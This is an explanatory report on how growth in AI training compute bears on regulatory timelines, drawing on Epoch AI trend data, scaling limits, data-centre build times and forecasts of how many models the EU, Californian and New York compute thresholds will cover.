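# What growth in AI training compute can and cannot say about how long regulators have

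## What is the argument from compute growth to the time left for regulation?

Developers train AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and for more than a decade the computation used to train the biggest models has grown several-fold every year. Many warnings that governments have only a few years to regulate AI start from that growth. The argument is roughly that if computation keeps growing at this rate, and a model that can do something dangerous will need some multiple of today's computation, then we can calculate how many years away that model is, and the law has to be ready before it arrives.

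Scharre (2024) made this kind of argument in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could be training their largest models with about 1,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, one of the leading models when he wrote, and that private companies could pay for it. He therefore urged policymakers to start building a regulatory framework at once. He argued that law moves more slowly than AI, that nobody can predict well what a new system will be able to do, and that models spread quickly once they exist, so waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

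The projection gives a date when AI training will reach a certain amount of computation. Getting from that date to a recommended date for legislation takes several more steps.

### The terms

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. If every chip ran at full speed the whole time, reaching 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) would take about 53,000 of these chips one week, or 5,300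 of them ten weeks.

Definitions of training compute differ. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first pass over general data. The EU's AI Act also counts post-training, the further training that follows, and the computation used to make artificial training data. In 2024 the choice made little difference, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. It matters more as developers put more of their computation into post-training.

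A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so models lose the label as newer ones overtake them.

Scaling laws are the main reason people expect more training compute to produce better models. Researchers found by experiment that as training compute, data and model size increase, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve. This error, called loss, measures how badly the model guesses, for example, the next word of a text. A low loss doesn't by itself mean that the model can do a job. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, and that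 a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may well be right, but a finer measure is of limited help to regulators, who often have to answer all-or-nothing questions, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

Developers also learn to do more with the same computation. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given capability takes less training compute to reach. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Scharre projects a 1,000-fold increase in training compute and a million-fold increase in effective compute, so in this projection better algorithms contribute as much as the extra computation.

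A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a model or its developer. The AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, above which a developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other things. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

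### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. The training compute of frontier models keeps growing by a factor of g each year.
2. Capability follows compute, so a model with F times today's training compute will have a certain capability.
3. That capability marks a certain risk, one serious enough to call for law.
4. Governments need a known lead time, L years, to bring rules into force.

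The arithmetic is short. After t years compute has grown by a factor of g^t. Setting that equal to F and taking logarithms gives

t = ln F / ln g

Suppose that compute grows 5-fold a year and that the worrying capability needs 100 times today's amount. Compute then reaches that level in t = ln(100)/ln(5), or about 2.9 years. Governments must start work within t − L years, so with a lead time L of two years they have a little over ten months to start.

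The logarithm makes the estimated date fairly insensitive to F. If the capability needs 1,000 times today's compute instead of 100, the date moves back by only 1.4 years. This is probably part of the argument's appeal, because someone can be badly wrong about the requirement and still be within a couple of years of the right date. But the estimate is this reliable only if some F exists, meaning that enough training compute alone brings the capability, and only while g stays constant. At 3-fold growth, the same 100-fold increase takes 4.2 years.

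Evidence on spending, chip supply and construction times bears on whether growth will continue, and some people have doubted for years that it will. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that developers could not long sustain the growth rate that OpenAI researchers had measured in 2018. More recently, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer to finish and investors will want to see returns before paying for the next step.

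Many critics see the link from compute to capability as the weakest part of the argument. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major existing or draft AI regulation relies on the belief that larger pre-training runs are the main driver of progress, and that recent events have undermined this belief. Four kinds of evidence bear on the link: measurements of algorithmic efficiency, results from inference-time scaling (letting a finished model use more computation on each task), benchmark scores, and signs that AI is speeding up AI research itself. None of these necessarily implies a later date. If a developer can get a dangerous capability by changing the method, with hardly any more training compute, the formula gives a date that is too late.

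Even a correct forecast of capability would not be enough to forecast risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. How much harm a capability does also depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Some dangerous tools need little compute. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The growth of frontier training runs is unrelated to when a tool like that appears.

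The lead time, L, depends on governments, so it cannot be estimated from data on chips. The evidence has to come from how long lawmakers took to make earlier rules and what happened to earlier deadlines.

If one of these premises is false, the calculation no longer justifies confidence in a particular year, but governments do not necessarily have more time. If compute growth halves while algorithms improve twice as fast, the dangerous model may still arrive when predicted, or earlier.

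### Four windows

"Time left" also needs an object. Take as an example a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A warning about it might concern any of four periods:

- The arrival window is the time until some model first has the capability.
- The diffusion window is the time between that first appearance and wide availability, when a small criminal group could use such a model too.
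- The threshold lifetime is the time for which a compute threshold, say 10^25 FLOP, still picks out the models that lawmakers meant it to cover.
- The restraint window is the time for which governments could still halt or limit AI development if they chose to.

Growth in computing does not threaten all of these in the same way, but people easily confuse them because it seems to threaten them all at once. Cheaper, faster hardware is a good example of the difference.

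Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of getting more compute per dollar. In their model, hardware determines how much compute a developer gets for its money, and algorithms determine how much performance it gets from that compute. If chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar, the developer with the largest budget gets a better model for the same money. They call this the performance effect, and it shortens the arrival window. Everyone else can match last year's best model for less money, which they call the access effect, and this shortens the diffusion window. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both hardware and algorithms improved.

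That assumes everyone can buy the new chips. If export controls or shortages keep them in the hands of a few leading companies, faster hardware still brings new capabilities sooner but doesn't help the followers catch up. Conversely, if the leading companies stopped enlarging their training runs, new capabilities would come more slowly, but existing ones would keep getting cheaper to reproduce. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, point out that a lot depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. A regulator can keep watching a handful of companies if the danger lies in having the most capable model in the world, but the number to watch keeps rising if the danger lies in a fixed level of skill.

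A compute threshold can become outdated by covering too much or too little, and no single adjustment can fix both problems. Cheaper hardware lets more developers train models with 10^25 FLOP, so the law covers more models, many of them well behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above that threshold in April 2025 and gave a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. Cheaper hardware changes who can build a model at 10^25 FLOP but, as Heim and Koessler stress, does not make such a model more dangerous. Better algorithms do change the danger, because they allow developers to train more capable models with compute below the threshold.

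Restraint depends on whether governments could find and supervise the chips. If dangerous training runs come to need fewer chips, inspectors would have to locate smaller clusters, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the amount of hardware to monitor may therefore grow over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that there are no clear points of no return, which makes this window harder to put a date on than the other three.

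### Why compute gets the attention

Although the argument has many weak steps, people use compute as an indicator mainly because they can count it and anticipate increases in it.

Large training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power, and very few companies can make the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are published, and with talent, which is hard to measure. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could check a developer's compute figures without reading its code.

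The timing may matter even more. Developers plan large runs carefully because of the expense, and they can calculate the training compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Regulators can therefore demand precautions, such as good security against theft, while training is still going on. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler's rough figures from 2024 put the computing bill for a final training run at $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small firms.

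Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could also use compute data, combined with trends in algorithms and talent, to forecast which capabilities might exist in coming years.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Regulators using it this way mostly compare models from the same period, built with broadly similar methods, so a developer who cuts training compute will generally get a weaker model. Estimating how long regulators have requires comparing today's models with models several years off, after the methods have changed. Effective compute would suit that comparison better, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to tie it to, and nobody can calculate it reliably until the model exists.

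## How fast is training compute growing, and what could slow it?

Most estimates of g, the yearly growth factor in the formula, trace back to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of over 3,700 AI models and estimates the training compute of as many as it can. According to its November 2026 page *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months and increased roughly 10,000-fold over the whole period.

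### How Epoch measures the trend

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate from language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against publication date. Its 90% interval is 4-fold to 6-fold growth a year, and that range widens as growth compounds. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end and 216-fold at the high end.

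Earlier estimates were a little lower. In 2022 the institute found about 4-fold growth a year for notable models since 2010, and in 2024 Epoch AI recommended an estimate of 4- to 5-fold. These studies covered different periods and different models, so the rise in the estimates from 4 to 5 is weak evidence that growth sped up.

Developers increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer and switching to faster ones. Epoch AI estimated that, for the largest models since 2018, the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplying these gives growth of about 3.6-fold a year, which is less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack at least one of these figures. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account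 for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

Newer chips also do more work per dollar, so spending rises more slowly than compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. These figures are consistent with compute growing fivefold a year, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. On the same logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for over three-quarters of the growth in compute, so the trend depends much more on budgets than on chip design.

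### Does the trend still hold?

The 5-fold figure mostly describes the years up to early 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after that date.

The public record on the largest training runs is thin. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run well into 2026.

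Some signs suggest that growth in training compute has paused. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote in its newsletter in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thought the most likely reason was better training data. But he found too little public data on post-training to estimate a trend in its compute, which may have grown without outsiders being able to see it.

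Outsiders have mostly used the supply of chips to guess how much compute went into training models released in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP to train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on that model, quotes his guess and adds that the figure is roughly on Epoch's trend line.

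Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.7 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. It performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 30% of that. If Anthropic gave a third of its chips to one run for three months, the run would total about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If it gave a tenth, the total would be about 3 × 10^26. Nobody outside the company knows the fraction, so an estimate of the run's compute can easily be off by a factor of three for that reason alone.

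On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the computation behind the company's models. Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models below 10^26 FLOP include some that advanced the frontier. The count includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

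The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, observed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Greenblatt's guess may therefore still be right. But some models that advanced the frontier about a year after Grok 4's release were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's compute. The size of the largest run and the compute used to train the most capable models previously rose together, but they may no longer do so, at least for Anthropic.

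Developers have started to publish a different measurement, pre-training loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both released loss curves in late 2026, and Anthropic's chart includes three internal models from August, September and November that it had not released (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Outsiders can't convert a loss into FLOP without knowing how efficient the developer's methods are. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies know the compute figure for each model and could publish it right away. McCandlish conceded that disclosure puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, which is the usual reason for secrecy, but judged the subject important enough to justify it.

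### What limits the size of a run

The compute in a training run is a product of four things:

run compute = world chip capacity × developer's share of it × fraction of the developer's chips on the run × length of the run

If all four grow, their growth rates multiply. The last three have limits, and once a developer reaches them, its training runs can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

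Run length will probably stop growing first. Suppose that a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date. Starting L years earlier buys L years of computing, but it also commits the developer to chips and methods that will be L years old at the end. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of the finished model is proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

which is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold. Then r = ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run lasts 8.6 months. The interval around that goes from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Since 2020 frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, so on current trends they reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. Without this contribution, 5-fold growth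 drops to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to make up for it.

The limit on the length of a training run depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. Ho's tentative best guess is that training methods and data together become about 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the formula gives a limit of about four and a half months, which developers may have already reached.

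The leading developers' share of the world's AI chips can still grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, while the world's total only tripled in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the AI chips in operation, and the five best-equipped developers had less than half. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

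After that they depend on the chip industry. The capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The stock of chips in use can grow faster or slower than sales for a while, but if sales keep growing at this rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

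Developers can also shift chips from experiments to final training runs. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its development compute in 2024 for experiments and other research, not final training runs. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reallocation could keep training compute growing 5-fold for another one or two years even if a company's total compute grew more slowly. A company can do this only once, and it gives up some of the experiments that produce better algorithms.

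Money constrains the industry as a whole more than it constrains any single training run. At Heim and Koessler's rough 2024 prices, a run of 10^28 FLOP would cost $7 billion, and chips have become cheaper since. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company with that budget could pay for such a run if it thought the result was worth the cost.

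In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of world output, and to consume most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. If the leading developers had taken up all the spare chips and still wanted their training compute to grow 4-fold a year, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold every year, given that chips improve by 49% a year per dollar. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this kind of growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Compute would still grow if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips every year and the new chips would be better.

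### Construction times and advance notice

Chips need buildings and electricity. The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and the highest power draw at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace continued for another three years, the largest site would draw about 12 gigawatts. Large American power plants, mostly well under one gigawatt, have historically taken two to six years to build.

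Bigger projects also take longer to start. Edelman and Ho estimated the wait at different levels of investment. A developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. They concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, and that a trillion-dollar cluster, which the trend then put at around 2030, would be delayed until about 2035.

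By late 2026 this slowdown had not shown up in spending. Edelman and Ho started from an OpenAI compute stock growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the annual growth in compute spending at 3-fold for OpenAI and 4-fold for Anthropic. Edelman and Ho's argument is about later and larger projects, so these figures don't refute it, but they suggest that the waiting times had not yet become the main constraint.

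Regulators can get early notice of large data centres, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build and researchers can follow its progress through satellite images and building permits. The largest existing site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI lists several sites that should exceed this, including one for Google DeepMind with the equivalent of 2 million in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, with 3.7 million in January 2028.

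This notice is imprecise and can be short. In 2025 Edelman and Ho expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than the current estimate, and xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Epoch AI's tracking covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Observers also can't tell from a building who will train what inside it. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models and then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic.

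The sites give an idea of which runs are physically possible. At 30% of full speed, Colossus 2 performs about 4.5 × 10^20 operations per second. It could repeat a run the size of Grok 4's in under two weeks. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take it about eight and a half months, right at the limit on run length, and Hyperion could do it in about three and a half months. The sites could already support much larger runs than any publicly known, so the recent lack of visible growth is probably the developers' choice. They have other uses for the chips, including experiments and serving customers, and could change their minds faster than anyone could build a data centre.

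### How much the growth rate changes the date

Suppose a government wants to know when a training run will reach 10^28 FLOP, which is 20 times Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. If compute grows 5-fold a year, it will take ln 20 / ln 5, or 1.9 years. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will take 3.3 years. The table adds two other starting points: 10^27, Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview, and 10^26, which most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below.

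| Growth per year | Years from 10^26 | Years from 5 × 10^26 | Years from 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The statistical uncertainty in Epoch's trend, 4-fold to 6-fold growth a year, moves the date in the middle column by only about half a year. Halving the growth factor to 2.5 delays it by 1.4 years. Secrecy adds about as much uncertainty as that. If the trend has continued unseen since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the 10^28 run arrives in spring 2027. If nobody has gone past 5 × 10^26 and 5-fold growth resumes in December 2026, it arrives in autumn 2028. A government with only public information can't tell which date to plan for.

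### Would slower compute growth delay capabilities?

A later date for 10^28 FLOP matters to a regulator only if capabilities slow down too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries to estimate how much they would slow. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete with a stated success rate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

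Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency in turn improves through experiments, which also need compute, and each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. If compute for experiments and for training grow together, the model reduces to

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research and training compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and λ/β measures how strongly extra experiments improve algorithms. Growth rates in this equation are logarithmic. The paper infers that γ is constant because both time horizon and compute had grown at steady rates since 2019. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If a developer's compute growth slowed from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, for example, the time horizon's doubling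 time would lengthen from seven months to nearly eleven.

One test of the constant γ compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes, and a single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups. Correcting for Meta's use of the same amount of data to train its small and large models raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon nearly three times as long. The test is modest because it covers only two families and the time horizons were mostly inferred from other benchmarks. The lines also flattened a little at the top.

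The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that a model will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer still, and the one for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years in the main version to seven.

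These projected delays depend on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, even if the number of researchers keeps rising as before. But the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than the number of human researchers.

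The steady seven-month doubling is also in doubt. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the doubling time since 2024 at roughly three months. Compute growth did not speed up to match. If that figure is right, something other than compute has been driving part of the gain, and a compute slowdown would cause less delay than Whitfill and colleagues calculate. Ho's observation that capabilities rose while training runs barely grew is easier to reconcile with their model, because their equation uses a company's total compute for research and training. OpenAI's total compute was quadrupling every year while its published models gave little sign of larger runs.

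## How long do compute thresholds in law stay useful?

A forecast of training compute can give a fairly good idea of how many models a legal compute threshold will cover and when it will stop singling out the largest ones. The forecast is direct evidence on both questions because nobody has to infer capability or danger from compute first.

### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its developer has basic documentation and copyright duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer has heavier duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and protecting it from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching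 this higher threshold or of expecting to reach it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that developers may already expect to reach it before training starts, because they allocate compute to large runs in advance.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become responsible for it. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the same purpose, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

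In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their models and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA. Since Trump revoked the order, California and New York have passed laws whose main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue over $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

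The revenue test protects small developers from the main duties as chips get cheaper. A start-up that can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 will be exempt until its revenue passes $500 million, even if its model is as dangerous as a large company's.

### Forecasting how many models the laws will cover

Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They projected how much compute the world will use for AI, divided it among models of different sizes, and then counted the models.

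They assumed that the total grows about 4.1-fold a year. To get this figure, they averaged the 6.3-fold annual growth they found in the training compute of known models from 2017 to 2023 with the 3.4-fold growth Romeo Dean forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, giving Dean's forecast three times the weight. They also assumed that 40% of the total goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% to training models for release in 2027 and 2028.

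The largest run of each year gets somewhere between 5% and 50% of this training compute. To divide up the rest, Kumar and Manning used a regularity in the data. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the largest run, the share of training compute spent on models of size m or smaller has been close to

m^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1

When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 90% of the compute, models between ten and a hundred times smaller get 9%, and so on. The simulation draws models at random from each tenfold band until it has used up the band's compute, then counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different growth rates, shares and values of k to get their 90% intervals.

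| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year-end | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year-end | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year-end | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new that year | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

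The totals rise faster each year, and a short calculation shows why. With k equal to 1, each band gets a tenth as much compute as the band above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size. Every band therefore gains about the same number of models a year, n. If the largest run uses C FLOP and the threshold is T, the number of new models above the threshold in a year is roughly

n × log10(C/T)

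In the median forecast, n is about 15. C grows 4.1-fold a year, which raises log10(C) by 0.6, so each year should bring about nine more new models than the year before. The median forecasts for the 10^25 FLOP threshold fit this well, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

In the same table, the median number of models is 23 above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. Raising a threshold tenfold therefore offsets about two years of growth in the number of covered models.

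The forecast is more sensitive to how concentrated the industry is than to how fast compute grows. When Kumar and Manning changed the weights on the two growth estimates, the 2028 median for 10^25 FLOP ranged only from 150 to 195. They put the largest run's share of all training compute between 5% and 50%. Each band has room for about 56 models if the share is 5%, but about five if it is 50%. They had only a few years of data to estimate that share.

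### How the forecast has done so far

Kumar and Manning mainly tested their model by running it for 2020 to 2023. All the observed counts fell inside its 90% intervals, but this is weak support because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. For the end of 2024, it gave a count of 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, but Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run from the data.

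Epoch AI later raised its count to 33 in a list that stops in mid-2025, which was on course for the forecast of 45 by the end of the year. It also named 22 more models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. The count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models and as speculative for ten. Where developers published too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. That method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models with known compute.

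There is less evidence about the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecast about 30 models above it by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its conservative and aggressive scenarios, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is close, at 24. Both forecasts may turn out too high, since Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but this is evidence from only one company.

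The forecasts are more likely to be too low for lower thresholds. Both rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes a model only if it is highly cited, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a performance record or has clear historical importance. Models near the frontier nearly always qualify, but models far behind it often don't. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable.

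This selection effect was small at 10^25 FLOP in 2025, but it will grow as the largest training runs move further above that size. By 2028, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be too ordinary to be listed. Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by lowering k to between 0.5 and 0.7, which assigns more of the compute to smaller models. This raises the median count for 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359, with an interval of 205 to 637. The median for 10^26 FLOP rises less, from 81 to 113. They don't know which value of k is right, so the correction is mainly useful for estimating how large the undercount could be.

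These figures don't measure how many models the EU will supervise. Some models above the threshold are never offered in Europe, and developers may keep a model out of the market to avoid the rules. But companies that heavily modify existing models could add to the number supervised.

Even so, the workload could be large. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models, and to fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of global turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 77 models in the median forecast for the end of 2026 fell under the Act, there would be about two models for each member of staff.

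### Fixed and relative thresholds

A law could instead set its threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could identify the largest existing model every three months and, for the next three months, cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The number of new models covered each year would then stay nearly flat, at a median of 14 to 16, though the uncertainty interval is wide.

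Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest known to Epoch AI, so this rule would currently set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate, only six reach it. If the largest run grew 5-fold in the next year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A steady workload helps the regulator, but achieving it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. One company's enormous run could also free all its competitors from the rules, even though their models would be no less dangerous than before. Kumar and Manning themselves say the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier.

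The tenfold rule also gives a way to date a fixed threshold. Suppose that a threshold T is up to date as long as the largest run is less than ten times bigger. If the largest run is now C and grows by a factor of g a year, the time left is

ln(10T/C) / ln g

When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run would reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold, in about five months. It took fourteen months, until Grok 3 passed that level in February 2025. The trend's date was nine months too early, but the threshold still went out of date, by this standard, six months before the duties attached to it began to apply.

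The 10^26 threshold in California and New York reaches the corresponding point with the first run above 10^27 FLOP. On the trend of 5-fold annual growth from Grok 4, this should have happened around the end of 2025. If nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4 and growth resumes in December 2026, it will happen around May 2027.

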